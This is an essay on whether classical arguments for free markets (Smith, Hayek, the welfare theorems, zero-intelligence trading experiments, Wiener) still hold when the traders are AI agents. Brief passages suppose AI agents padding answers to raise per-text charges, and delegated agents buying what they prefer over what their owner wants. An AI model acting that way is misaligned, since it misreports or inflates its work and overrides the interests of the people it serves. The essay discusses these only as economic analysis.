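# Does free competition still improve outcomes when the competitors are not human?

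## The classical argument and its assumptions

The invisible hand is the common name for the claim that people who pursue their own ends under open competition tend to produce results that are good for one another, without intending to. The moral philosopher Adam Smith made the claim famous in 1776. The economist Friedrich Hayek added a separate argument about knowledge in 1945, and Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved a version of Smith's claim in the early 1950s. Much of the case for leaving markets alone still rests on this work.

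Smith and Hayek were writing about people. Firms now sell AI agents, which are software systems that plan and act towards a goal with little step-by-step direction, and their actions include buying, selling and bargaining. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) examines what happens to the classical results when the traders are artificial systems whose goals come from commercial training. The answer depends on what those results claim. The popular version blurs together arguments that rest on different premises, so replacing human traders with AI agents could undermine one argument without affecting another.

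### Smith's two passages

Smith explains why people divide up their work in an early chapter of *The Wealth of Nations*, *Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour* (in Econlib's edition). A person in a commercial society constantly needs help from great numbers of strangers, but a whole lifetime is barely enough to make a few friends, so he can't rely on goodwill. He has to offer other people something they want, and Smith thinks every bargain comes down to an offer of that kind. In a famous line, he concludes that we owe our dinner to tradesmen's self-interest, not to "the benevolence of the butcher, the brewer, or the baker".

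Smith's claim is modest, since he doesn't say that butchers lack kindness, that the price of meat is fair, or that a town full of such bargains makes the best possible use of its cattle. He also assumes that the customer has something to offer. His exception is the beggar, who gets his whole living from charity and then swaps the old clothes people give him for ones that suit him better.

In the chapter, Smith traces the division of labour to a propensity to barter that he finds in all people and in no other animal. He thinks this propensity more likely follows from reason and speech than is a basic fact about human beings, but he leaves the question open as outside his subject. If he is right about reason and speech, anything that can reason and talk, including software, could be a trader in his sense.

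Smith also thinks people start out nearly equal. In his view, a philosopher and a street porter were much alike until the age of six or eight, and most of the later difference came from their occupations. The gains from exchange don't depend on this near-equality. In the same chapter, Smith says that very different talents are useful to one another once people can trade what they make. Near-equality probably matters more for how the gains are divided, since few people start hopelessly behind when everyone is nearly equal, though Smith doesn't draw that conclusion.

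The invisible hand appears much later in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations*, and in a narrower context than its fame suggests. In Book IV, Smith is arguing against tariffs and import bans. He reasons that when profits are equal or nearly equal, a merchant prefers to keep his capital close to home, where he can watch it, judge the character of the people he trusts with it, and navigate the courts if someone cheats him. Capital kept at home employs people there. Smith's example is an Amsterdam merchant who ships corn from Königsberg to Lisbon and wine back the other way. He is so uneasy at having his capital out of sight that he brings part of both cargoes through Amsterdam and pays for the extra loading.

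Next, whoever employs capital looks for the use whose product will fetch the most, since his profit rises and falls with that value. The yearly revenue of a society equals the exchangeable value of everything it produces in the year. So each merchant, looking for security and gain, pushes his society's revenue as high as he can, "led by an invisible hand" to an end he never intended.

Smith hedges this claim more than his admirers usually do. He writes that the merchant "frequently" promotes the interest of society, and that it is "not always" the worse for society that he didn't mean to. The benefit is an increase in total revenue, regardless of who receives it, and it goes to one country. Wight, in *The Treatment of Smith's Invisible Hand*, describes the unintended result as more investment in the home country, with the output and employment that follow. Equitable Growth's *Must-read* on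 the passage attributes the good outcome to merchants' attachment to home and the advantages of gathering trade in one place, and notes that it is good for Amsterdam, not for Lisbon or Königsberg. The most quoted argument for free markets therefore depends partly on a psychological fact about merchants, that they get nervous when they can't see their money. Without that unease, Smith would have no reason to expect traders to favor investment at home, though he could still expect them to put capital to its most valuable use, since that requires only a desire for profit.

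Smith allows exceptions too. In the same chapter, *Of Restraints Upon the Importation from Foreign Countries*, he accepts burdens on foreign trade for the sake of national defence, and taxes on imports that match taxes on the same goods at home. He adds that a government may need, out of humanity, to open a long-protected trade slowly, because a sudden flood of cheap goods could put thousands of people out of their usual work, although he expects most of them to find other jobs. He is also suspicious of merchants. They and manufacturers live together in towns, so they can combine against everyone else more easily than farmers, who are scattered across the country. Profit-seeking raises the revenue of society when it makes something more valuable, but Smith knew that people could also seek profit by keeping rivals out.

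### The people Smith had in mind

Smith published a book on ethics, *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), seventeen years before *The Wealth of Nations*. Both grew out of one lecture course at Glasgow, in which he taught ethics in the second part and the wealth of states in the last. It's reasonable to suppose that he had the same kind of people in mind in both books.

The competitors Adam Smith describes care about other people. *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* opens with the chapter *Of Sympathy*, where he says that however selfish we suppose man to be, something in his nature makes the happiness of others necessary to him, even when he gets nothing from it except the pleasure of seeing it. They also care what others think of them. AdamSmithWorks' *TMS Reading Guide* quotes the passage in which Smith brings a solitary man into society for the first time. The man notices that people approve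 of some of his passions and are disgusted by others, and his spirits rise or fall with their reactions. *Competition and Justice in Adam Smith* (Jütten 2023) argues that even the drive to compete comes from this desire for recognition, which commercial society harnesses.

Smith never measures how much his economic argument depends on these feelings. But a baker who dreads his neighbours' contempt has a reason beyond the risk of losing customers not to put chalk in the flour, even if nobody would find out for years. The Amsterdam merchant who prefers to deal with people whose character he can judge assumes that they have a character to judge. The self-interest of such traders is already restrained a good deal, so someone who sees it turn out well can't easily tell how much of the result is due to the restraint.

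### Hayek on prices and knowledge

Smith's arguments are mainly about motives, but he says in passing that a man with capital can judge his local situation much better than any statesman could. Hayek (1945) developed this idea into a separate argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, which he wrote in response to Oskar Lange, an economist who defended a form of market socialism.

Hayek says that finding the best use of resources would be a problem of pure logic if a planner knew everyone's preferences and all the available means of production. No planner ever does, because the relevant knowledge exists only as scattered, often contradictory bits held by separate people. Hayek concedes that a committee of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, but he is concerned with knowledge of particular circumstances of time and place, such as which machine is standing idle, which cargo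 ship is about to sail half empty, or who has surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supply. People can't send this knowledge to a central office as statistics, because the statistician has to lump together items that differ in location and quality, and the decision may depend on those differences.

Decisions therefore have to be left to the person on the spot. That person doesn't know what is happening everywhere else, but can learn what matters from prices. Suppose somebody finds a new use for tin, or a tin mine closes. Either way, the price rises and tin users economise. They don't know which happened, and Hayek stresses that they don't need to. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn, so users of the substitutes economise too. The adjustment spreads through the economy although hardly anyone knows what set it off. Hayek compares a trader watching prices to an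 engineer watching the hands of a few dials.

He gives no data, and his claim is weaker than some accounts suggest. He writes that the adjustments are "probably never 'perfect'" and that the system works less well as prices grow rigid. He finds it remarkable that tens of thousands of strangers move in the right direction without anyone giving an order.

This argument assumes very little about the traders' characters. They needn't be sympathetic, honest or even especially clever, as long as they know things that others don't and act on that knowledge when prices move. The argument also depends on a strong assumption about the world, that knowledge is scattered and impossible to collect. Hayek treats this as a plain fact about society, and in 1945 he could hardly have done otherwise, but it is partly a fact about how much one mind can take in.

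### The first welfare theorem

The mathematical version needs a few terms. A trader's endowment is what the trader owns before trade begins, including the ability to work. A price-taker is a trader too small to move prices by its own choices. A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices and trades at which every price-taking trader does the best it can with what its endowment is worth, and every market clears, so that buyers want exactly as much of each good as sellers offer. And an outcome is Pareto efficient when no feasible change would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. (The name comes from the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto.)

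The first welfare theorem is the result that, under certain conditions, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. The conditions are these:

- Every trader takes prices as given.
- Markets are complete. Anything that anyone cares about has a price, which in full strictness includes goods for delivery next year and goods for delivery only if it rains.
- There are no externalities, an externality being an effect on others that no price makes the actor take into account. Smoke from the baker's chimney over the neighbour's washing is one.
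- Wants are never fully satisfied. Economists call this local nonsatiation: close to any bundle of goods there is another bundle, perhaps only slightly different, that the trader would like better.
- Ownership is secure. Traders can spend what their endowments are worth and no more, and nobody gets goods except by paying for them. Textbooks seldom list this one, because their models contain no theft to begin with.
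- The set of traders is fixed before trade starts, and so are their preferences.

The last condition also usually goes unstated. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026), a preprint that restates the theorem for economies with AI in them, makes it explicit. Perrier points out that the classical version takes for granted who counts as having welfare, assumes that whoever makes a choice is also the one whose welfare is at stake, and treats machines only as tools.

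The proof is short, and the answer to our question depends on its assumptions. Suppose that an equilibrium exists but, contrary to the theorem, some other feasible division of the goods would leave nobody worse off and make at least one trader, call her Ada, better off.

1. Ada's new bundle must cost more than her endowment is worth. She likes it better than the bundle she chose, so if she could have afforded it she would have bought it.
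2. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their endowment is worth. Suppose Ben's cost less. He would have money to spare, and since there is always some nearby bundle that he'd like better still, he could have afforded one of those. That bundle would beat the one he actually chose, and he was supposed to have chosen the best he could afford.
3. Now add up over all the traders. The new bundles together cost strictly more than all the endowments together are worth.
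4. But the new bundles can contain only the goods that the traders brought with them. At the same prices, the same goods can't be worth more than themselves. So the supposed improvement is not feasible, and the equilibrium was efficient after all.

With p for prices, y for each trader's new bundle and ω for each trader's endowment, step 3 gives Σ p·y > Σ p·ω, but feasibility gives Σ p·y ≤ Σ p·ω as long as no price is negative. The same contradiction follows with production if firms maximise profit at the going prices, because no other feasible production plan is then worth more at those prices.

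These steps use most of the conditions. Step 2 depends on nonsatiation. Price-taking keeps Ada's budget fixed while she considers other bundles. Step 1 would fail with externalities, because Ada might then be better off only because the baker's smoke had stopped, while her own bundle cost the same as before. If a market were missing, the sums in step 3 would leave out something that people care about. And if preferences could shift during trading, the meaning of "better off" could change from one step to the next.

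The theorem doesn't guarantee that an equilibrium exists, or that real traders would find it. Hayek had this sort of analysis in mind when he complained that economists assume the knowledge problem away by treating everyone's information as given. He called it a useful preliminary to the main problem and no more than that. The theorem therefore formalizes only one strand of what Smith and Hayek believed.

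### A market with two traders

A small example shows how little follows from calling an outcome "efficient". Two traders, Ada and Ben, exchange two goods, x and y. Each values a bundle by multiplying the two quantities, so 4 units of x with 3 of y is worth 12, and a bundle missing either good is worth nothing. A trader with these tastes always spends half the budget on each good.

Ada starts with 10 units of x and no y, and Ben starts with 10 units of y and no x. Suppose y costs 1 and x costs p. Ada's endowment is worth 10p, and she spends half of that on x, which gets her 5 units. Ben's is worth 10, and he spends half of that on x, which gets him 5/p units. There are 10 units of x in total, so the market clears when 5 + 5/p = 10, which gives p = 1. The goods trade one for one, and each trader ends with 5 units of each. Each trader's value rises from 0 to 25.

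Ada needs at least 10 units in total to keep a value of at least 25, since 5 of each good is the smallest total that gives a product of 25. The same is true of Ben. There are only 20 units, so neither can gain unless the other loses. With both prices at 1, a bundle's cost equals its number of units, so this argument is the theorem's proof applied to this example.

In the next case, only the initial ownership changes. Ada starts with one unit of x, and Ben has the other 9 units of x and all 10 of y. Ada demands half a unit of x at any price, and Ben demands (9p + 10)/(2p) units. The market again clears at p = 1. Ada ends with half a unit of each good, and Ben with nine and a half of each.

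| | Ada starts with (x, y) | Ben starts with (x, y) | Price of x in terms of y | Ada ends with | Ben ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even ownership | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | 1 | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
| Uneven ownership | (1, 0) | (9, 10) | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (9.5, 9.5) |

Both still gain from the trade, as Ada's value goes from 0 to 0.25 and Ben's from 90 to 90.25. The second outcome is as efficient as the first, because Ada can't be given more without taking something from Ben. Someone looking only at the price, or only at the market's efficiency, couldn't tell the two situations apart.

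The example assumes that both traders act as if they were too small to move the price, although with only two traders, each can move it. Suppose that in the even case Ada, who owns all the x, instead sets a price of 2. Ben still spends 5 units of y on x, but now gets only 2.5 units for them. Ada ends with 7.5 of x and 5 of y, worth 37.5 to her, and Ben's value falls to 12.5. This time the outcome is inefficient. If Ada traded one more unit of x for one more of y, her value would rise to 39 and Ben's to 14, but that trade doesn't happen at her price. Market power alone causes the inefficiency, since the goods, tastes and endowments are the same as before.

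### Three questions the theorem leaves open

Nothing in the proof requires Ada and Ben to be human. Each has to rank bundles and pick the best affordable one, and software can do that. The proof therefore applies to markets of machines wherever its conditions hold, but whether that is good news depends on matters the proof takes as given.

One is whom the outcome is efficient for. Go back to the uneven case and put an autonomous agent in Ben's place, meaning an AI agent that acts on goals of its own rather than for an owner. If its satisfaction counts, the split of half a unit against nine and a half is efficient. If only Ada's counts, the same split is a terrible waste, since handing her everything would raise her value from 0.25 to 100 and harm nobody on the list. Perrier builds this into his version of the theorem. Someone has to settle the list of those who count before trade begins,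 and an outcome that is efficient under one list may not be under another. (He doesn't claim that any current AI system belongs on it.)

The problem takes a different form with a delegated agent, an AI agent that acts in the market on behalf of a person or firm. Step 1 of the proof is that Ada couldn't have afforded the better bundle, since otherwise she would have bought it. That doesn't follow when software buys for her and ranks bundles differently than she does. She may have been able to afford the better bundle, but the software bought one it ranked higher.

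The theorem also assumes that traders pay for what they take, accept the going price, and leave each other's wants alone, and it gives them no opportunity to do otherwise. Real traders can break these rules, but some mixture of courts, competition, conscience and the fear of disgrace restrains them. Smith's merchants were subject to all four, while an AI agent might be subject to only some. Perrier has to add a condition that no participant can manipulate another's beliefs or preferences without paying for it or coming under some form of governance. The classical theorem includes that condition implicitly by assuming "fixed preferences". Its proof works by adding up budgets, so it doesn't cover a trader strong enough to seize goods, whom no budget constrains.

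Finally, the outcome depends on who owns what at the start. Under the further conditions of the second welfare theorem, a companion result, a society can reach any efficient outcome through markets by first redistributing the endowments, but neither theorem gives a reason to expect that anyone will redistribute them. In the uneven case, skill at trading would hardly have helped Ada. Ben starts with a value of 90 and won't accept less, so even the best deal she could get from him leaves her with about 0.51 of each good instead of 0.5.

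## The view that markets work whatever the traders are like

The proof of the first welfare theorem assumes little about Ada and Ben, but it does require each of them to pick the best bundle they can afford. Several economists have argued that markets can work even when traders choose less well than that. They think most of the benefit of markets comes from budgets, bankruptcy and the rules of trading, which constrain clever and stupid traders alike. If they are right, replacing people with AI agents should change little as long as the rules stay in place.

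### Order without good decisions

Gary Becker made part of this case in 1962, in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory*. Economists usually derive the law of demand, that people buy less of a good when its price rises, from the assumption that people choose sensibly. Becker considered consumers who choose at random among all the bundles of goods that use up their whole budget, with each bundle equally likely. Peck (2006) explains in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer* that these consumers still buy less of a good, on average, when its price rises.

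Suppose a consumer has m to spend and good x costs p. The most she can buy is m/p, and if she chooses at random, she buys half of that on average, m/(2p). If the price doubles, her average purchase halves, even though she doesn't react to the price, because she can no longer afford some of the bundles she might have picked.

Ada and Ben, who always spent half their budgets on each good, had exactly this demand. So a large crowd of random Adas and Bens, starting with the even endowments, would trade at about the same market-clearing price as a crowd of careful ones. But the random traders would be worse off. Ada's careful choice of 5 units of each good was worth 25 to her, while a random pick from the same budget line is worth about 16.7 on average. Someone who saw only the price and total sales couldn't tell the two crowds apart. Becker's result describes how markets behave and leaves open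 whether buyers get what they want.

It also does not explain where prices come from. Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, recounts the economist Israel Kirzner's objection that Becker's consumers take prices as given. According to Econlib's summary, Kirzner concluded from this that not everyone in a market can be a price-taker, and that at least some traders must be acting on purpose.

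Armen Alchian had already made a similar argument about firms in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). A firm facing an uncertain future can't choose the action with the highest profit, he points out, because every action has a spread of possible results. Firms survive if their profits turn out positive, whether through planning or luck. He imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they chose at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might credit them with foresight. If the petrol were moved to another road, the moving traffic would be found there instead, although no traveller had changed route.

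Alchian argues that firms survive by doing better than their actual competitors, even if all of them loaf, so the survivors need not be excellent. Surviving for a long time doesn't prove much either, because it can be luck. He borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

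This argument does not require the firm's managers to be human, and it may work even better for software. A firm that succeeds by luck may not know which of its habits to keep, and its rivals may not know which to copy, but anyone with access to a profitable program can copy it exactly. Still, selection rewards whatever is profitable. In Alchian's story, that depends on where the petrol is, which the travellers do not control.

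### Traders who bid at random

Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder took up Becker's idea in 1993 in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*. Their random traders announce prices themselves, so the experiment partly answers Kirzner.

In the design that Ladley (2012) describes in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, each market had twelve traders, divided into buyers and sellers of an unnamed good. The experimenters gave each buyer a value for each unit and each seller a cost for each unit. A buyer's profit on a unit was its value minus the price paid, and a seller's profit was the price minus the cost. Traders knew only their own values or costs.

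The traders used a continuous double auction, in which any buyer can announce a bid and any seller an offer at any time. Each new bid must be higher than the standing bid, and each new offer must be lower than the standing offer. When a bid and an offer meet or cross, a trade happens at whichever price was announced first, and all other bids and offers lapse.

Gode and Sunder ran this auction with three kinds of traders under five patterns of supply and demand. Graduate business students traded for four minutes at a time, using whatever strategies they liked. The other two kinds were programs, which traded for 30 seconds at a time. Unconstrained programs named any whole-number price from 1 to 200 with equal probability, even if the trade would lose money. Constrained programs also chose at random, but couldn't name a price that would give them a loss. Neither kind of program learned or observed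 the market.

| Traders | How they set prices | Share of the possible gains from trade |
|---|---|---|
| Business students | Their own judgement | Close to 99% |
| Constrained programs | At random, without loss-making prices | Close to 99% |
| Unconstrained programs | At random from 1 to 200 | 90% or less |

Profits were also further from competitive levels among the unconstrained programs than in the other two groups. Gode and Sunder concluded that the invisible hand "may be more powerful than some may have thought" because it could produce order even from irrational traders.

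The ban on losses alone can't explain the 99%. Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, gives an example in which buyers value five units at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and sellers have five units that cost them 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The total gain is largest, at 24 − 9 = 15, when the three buyers with the highest values trade with the three sellers with the lowest costs. But the ban also allows the buyer at 10 to trade with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so on. Each of those five trades gains 1, so the total is 5, a third of the maximum.

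The auction makes that bad pairing unlikely. A buyer with a value of 10 can bid anything up to 10, so she tends to outbid a buyer who has to stop at 4, and low-cost sellers likewise tend to undercut high-cost ones. Traders who miss out can try again. As the buyers with the highest values and the sellers with the lowest costs finish and leave, the range of possible prices narrows, and the last trades tend to be near the competitive price. *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient* (Gode and Sunder, 1997) attributes high efficiency to a market's observable rules, provided that traders follow them. Ladley also reports that random traders again came close to the competitive outcome in a later version with two goods and no fixed list of values, much like Ada and Ben's market.

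### How much the rules achieved

Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, found that the prices random traders reach depend on the shape of the supply and demand curves. When the curves are asymmetric, the average price can be far from the competitive one, and simple probability is enough to predict the gap.

Suppose a market has four buyers who each value one unit at 150, and eight sellers who can each supply one unit at a cost of 50. The competitive price is 50, because sellers outnumber buyers. Sellers who choose prices at random, but never below cost, often sell above 50, so the average price is too high. Yet every trade creates a gain of 100, whichever buyer and seller make it, so the market is perfectly efficient once all four buyers have traded. The efficiency figure doesn't show that sellers have kept money that would have gone to buyers if the sellers had competed attentively.

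Cliff and Bruten's remedy was a trader capable of simple learning, which came much closer to the human results. Cliff reports in *ZIP60* that these programs later outperformed people in experiments that mixed the two. A little intelligence can therefore considerably affect who gets the gains from trade, even where it hardly changes the total.

Gjerstad and Shachat go further in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* and deny that random traders' prices converge at all. In their comparison, the typical spread of prices within a trading period (the median standard deviation) was 8.53 for constrained random traders, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for traders who formed simple beliefs about which offers others would accept. Prices in the random markets narrow towards the end of each period but scatter again when the next one opens. This supports Kirzner's point about prices, at least if a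 market price means one that traders can still rely on in the next period.

Gjerstad and Shachat also object to how Gode and Sunder treated the ban on losses, as a budget limit that the market imposes. A market can reasonably stop a buyer from bidding money she doesn't have. But to stop her from paying more than the good is worth to her, the organisers would have to know her private value and confiscate any cash above it. Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the ban is a feature of the traders, who refuse bad deals, and not a rule of the market. Tubaro likewise thinks the programs have more than zero intelligence.

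I think this criticism is right, but a defender of the view can give up the label and keep most of the result. Refusing a trade that costs more than it is worth is a very low standard of rationality, and any program can meet it if somebody tells it what the good is worth. The experimenters supplied that value in the laboratory, but an agent shopping for Ada would have to infer it from what she says and does, and could get it wrong without breaking any rule of the auction.

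Other changes to the setting weaken the result too. In the original auction, every trade cancelled the standing bids and offers, so everyone drew new prices. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes that feature and reports that refusing to trade at a loss is then no longer enough for efficiency, while learning helps a great deal. Ladley cites work in which efficiency fell when random traders took part in several linked markets. Sunder now makes a more limited claim than the 1993 paper's slogan suggests, writing in *The importance of structural rationality* (2023) that some market outcomes hold up whatever the traders' intelligence and others are sensitive to it.

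### From random programs to AI agents

Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed in 1988 that computing systems could run as markets, with programs buying and selling resources such as processor time. In *Market-aware agents for a multiagent world*, Wellman and Wurman (1998) defined a computational market as any collection of software agents that interact through a price system. These proposals treat a market as an engineering method for sharing resources among programs without a central scheduler.

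Wellman and another computer scientist, David Parkes, made a broader argument in *Science* in 2015. According to Harvard Magazine, they see AI researchers as trying to build the perfectly rational agent that economists assume, and they ask whether economic theory might suit machines better than people. But Parkes told the magazine that AI will never be perfectly rational, because some problems are too hard to compute, and that it may depart from rationality in its own ways.

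The most persuasive argument for this view combines Gode and Sunder's result, that markets do well when traders bid at random, with the theoretical result that markets do well when traders optimise perfectly. AI agents presumably fall somewhere in between, so on this argument there is little reason to expect markets to do badly with them.

Neither extreme includes strategic traders. The welfare theorem assumes that traders accept the going price, and random bidders can't plan their bids. In the earlier example, Ada owned all the x and gained by charging 2 for it instead of 1, but this wasted a trade. A random bidder wouldn't deliberately hold out for that price, but a capable agent might. In that case, good results at the two extremes are little evidence of how markets work with traders in between.

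A defender can answer that better rules can deal with strategic traders, as in an example from Parkes. Advertisers on Google's search pages used to pay whatever they bid. They soon used programs that tried to bid just enough to keep their place on the page, and the constant adjustments overloaded the search engines' systems. Google then began charging each winner the next-highest bid. Guessing rivals' bids became less useful, and the cycles of rising and falling bids settled down. The advertisers' motives had not changed, so the improvement came from the new rule. But somebody had to notice the problem and have the power to change the rule.

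Different AI models can end up with very different shares of the gains under the same rules. *Market-Bench* (2026) tested 20 language models in a simulated market where they bid for supplies and ran shops. Only a few consistently increased their capital, while many roughly broke even.

The economics of imperfect information may apply to AI agents more easily than the welfare theorem does. In *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed*, Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue that adverse selection, moral hazard and reputation will persist as forces when AI agents sell their labour. Adverse selection arises when clients can't tell good workers from bad ones before hiring them, and moral hazard arises when they can't see what the worker does. Reputation, the record of past work, helps with both.

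In their model the client sees neither the agent's ability nor its effort, so payment can depend only on the result. The agent keeps the payment minus the cost of its effort. The agent need not be human. An AI agent that charges by the amount of text it processes, for example, has a reason to write needlessly long answers. The argument is theoretical, but I find it convincing, because hidden information causes the problem and an AI agent's work can be even harder to watch than a person's. But it is awkward support for the view, because adverse selection and moral hazard, which would persist if the argument is right, are two of the standard reasons why markets work badly.

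### An economy made of AI agents

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, apply market rules inside an AI system. They cite Hayek as inspiration, and their design also has much in common with Alchian's ideas. The agents all run on the same language model but have different written instructions. Each has virtual money, a fixed bid, and a condition that determines when it may act.

At each step of a task, the eligible agent with the highest bid wins the right to act. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, or to the house if it goes first, and collects any reward that its action earns. Suppose a planner bids 2, an executor 3 and a checker 4, and a correct answer earns 10. The planner pays 2 and receives 3 from the executor. The executor pays 3 and receives 4 from the checker. The checker pays 4 and receives the reward of 10. All three make a profit, although only the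 checker collects the reward. If the plan had been so bad that no other agent would act on it, the planner would have lost its 2.

Between tasks every agent pays rent, and the system deletes any whose money falls below zero. Some replacements are slightly altered copies of rich agents, and others are corrected versions of bankrupt ones. The first time a new agent is eligible, the system sets its bid just above its rivals' bids, so it gets at least one chance to act.

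The researchers tested the system on five tasks. Most of its agents had handicaps, such as a short limit on their answers or access to only one tool. The single agents it competed against could use everything the task offered, but the debating agents in the financial task also had handicaps.

| Task | Economy of Minds | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems, correct answers | 43.9% on average, 57.0% in the best run | 51.9% for a single agent on the same model |
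| Financial research, score | 60.0% | 45.0% for a single agent, 50.0% for agents that debate |
| Scientific research, accuracy | 8.5% on average, 20.0% in the best run | 1.8% on average, 5.0% in the best run, for a self-improving rival system |
| Chip accelerator design, energy use times delay (lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1 for a single agent on the same model |
| Moving data between computers, cost (lower is better) | 673 on average, 657 in the best run | 930 for a rival system that evolves code |

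The headline mathematics score of 57.0% comes from the best run, and the average run did worse than the single agent. But the same population scored 15.9% before training, so selection clearly improved it. The settings seem to have mattered less. When the researchers changed the rent or the rewards, the average fell to between 39.0% and 41.8%.

John (2026), in *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, reports that the populations had only 10 to 17 agents, and that the team still plans to compare its approach with stronger single models on equal computing budgets. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Effective Communication*, give the general idea some support with a separate system. They made language agents bid for the right to speak, and report that agents that learned when to keep quiet scored well on reasoning tests.

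Economy of Minds is a limited test of free competition among AI agents. Its agents decide whether to enter an auction, but not how much to bid. They can't refuse to pay, hide money or rewrite the rules, because the code moves the money. The researchers also decide what earns a reward. Gode and Sunder's experiment is limited in the same way, since the experimenters assigned every value and cost. Both experiments support the claim that simple or restricted traders can serve wants that somebody has already specified, but neither shows whose wants AI agents will bring to a real market.

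### Whether machine prices would still carry knowledge

A follower of Hayek might object that machine trading would end price discovery, the process by which trading reveals what things are worth. Hayek valued prices because they reflect what people know individually and act on when they trade. If software sets the price on both sides, it may be responding mostly to other software. Harvard Magazine mentions a 2011 price war between programs that left an out-of-print biology book about flies on sale at Amazon for $23 million. That price contained no information about what any reader would pay.

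On this view, Hayek's argument depends on traders knowing different things, and they don't have to be human. Yilun Du, senior author of *Economy of Minds*, told John that prices let agents with partial information learn which of them have useful tools. Software could bring more local knowledge into prices than people do. A factory's agent could offer an hour on a machine that is idle at three in the morning, for a sum too small to be worth a manager's time. By 2015, algorithms drove an estimated 70% or more of American stock trades, and share prices still move when companies report bad news.

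I think this reply is strong for facts about supply but weaker for facts about wants. A sensor can detect an idle machine, but Ada may not know how much she would pay for a quieter flat until she has to choose, and an agent that never asks her will have to guess. If the guesses were independent, many errors would cancel out across a large market, much as the random choices of Becker's consumers do. But agents built on the same model may all guess wrong in the same direction, and then adding more of them won't correct the price.

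## The view that the argument depends on human limits

The random bidders in Gode and Sunder's experiment couldn't plan, and the traders in the welfare theorem accept the going price even when they could move it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener thought that traders who plan perfectly and care only about winning would make a market unstable, and that real societies have whatever order they do because people are less clever and less ruthless. If he was right, tolerable results from human competition are weak evidence about competition among far more capable AI agents.

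### Wiener's objection

In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) attacks the belief that free competition is homeostatic, meaning that it corrects its own disturbances the way a body keeps its temperature steady. According to this belief, bargainers who all try to buy low and sell high will produce stable prices and the greatest common good. Wiener replies that a market is a game, so John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of games applies to it. Their theory assumes what Wiener calls "perfectly intelligent, perfectly ruthless operators", who always follow the policy with the greatest expected reward.

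The theory often leads to a definite line of play when there are two such players, but it frequently doesn't with three and hardly ever does with a large number. Greed drives the players into coalitions, but nothing determines which coalition forms, and most end in betrayal. If the players get tired of this and agree to live in peace, whoever breaks the agreement at the right moment gets the biggest reward. Wiener concludes that "there is no homeostasis whatever".

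His evidence is weak. He points to booms and slumps, revolutions and wars, but slumps can have many causes and a war is an odd example of free competition. Betrayal also isn't always bad for everybody else. Smith suspected merchants of combining against the public, and when such merchants cheat on one another, their customers get lower prices.

Wiener also admits that assuming perfect players distorts the facts. Clever, unprincipled people seldom play only against each other, because there are always fools who are more profitable to exploit. He thinks a fool is about as predictable as a rat in a maze, so advertisers and political parties can use polls and audience ratings to find out which lies will sell cigarettes or win votes. They haven't perfected this, though, because "no man is either all fool or all knave". The average person is fairly intelligent about things that come to his direct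 attention and fairly generous about suffering he sees himself.

These modest qualities work best in a small place. Wiener describes a long-settled country community that looks after its unfortunate members, keeps up its roads, and forgives people who have offended once or twice, since everyone has to go on living with them. A man who habitually takes advantage of his neighbours feels their disapproval until he has to leave. In a large society, privacy and anonymity protect the powerful from public opinion, and libel law and ownership of the press protect them from criticism.

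AI agents could bring about either of the two dangers Wiener has in mind. Equally clever agents might bargain with one another and never reach an agreement, while those dealing with ordinary people might exploit them indefinitely.

### A game that never settles

A small game illustrates the first danger. Ada, Ben and a third player, Cass, have 100 to divide, and any two of them can impose a division by majority vote. Suppose Ada and Ben agree to take 50 each. Cass would get nothing, so she offers Ada 60, and the bargaining continues.

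| Proposal | Ada | Ben | Cass | Who gains by switching to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 50 | 0 | |
| Second | 60 | 0 | 40 | Ada and Cass |
| Third | 0 | 45 | 55 | Ben and Cass |
| Fourth | 50 | 50 | 0 | Ada and Ben |

The fourth proposal is the same as the first. Starting from a different division wouldn't help, because any division gives somebody more than nothing, and the other two can vote to take that share. Even an equal split fails, since Ada and Ben could each have 50 instead of about 33. In economics, the core is the set of outcomes that no group can improve on by dealing only among themselves, and in this game it is empty.

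Perfectly intelligent players might betray each other less than Wiener expected. If Ada looks two moves ahead, she can see that accepting 60 from Cass may leave her with nothing, so she may stay loyal to Ben. But foresight doesn't determine which two players will team up, and it doesn't help the one they leave out. If Ada and Ben stay loyal, they can keep Cass at zero for as long as they like.

Three friends who found 100 in the street would probably split it equally. Two of them could get more by ganging up on the third, but most people would be ashamed to suggest it. Wiener credits this sort of limit with keeping order among people.

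### The reply from large markets

The voting game is a strange model of a market because nobody in it owns anything. In a market, a group that dislikes the terms offered can leave and trade among its own members, but only with the goods they brought. The best reply to Wiener is a theorem about such coalitions.

The economist Francis Edgeworth suggested the idea in 1881. *The Edgeworth Conjecture* (Boyd, 2022) explains it with three traders. If Ada wants to trade with Bill and Chris, she has to offer them more than they could get by trading with each other. More traders can make more alternative deals, and Edgeworth conjectured that bargaining in a very large market would end at the competitive equilibrium. Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved a version of this in *A limit theorem on the core of an economy* (1963).

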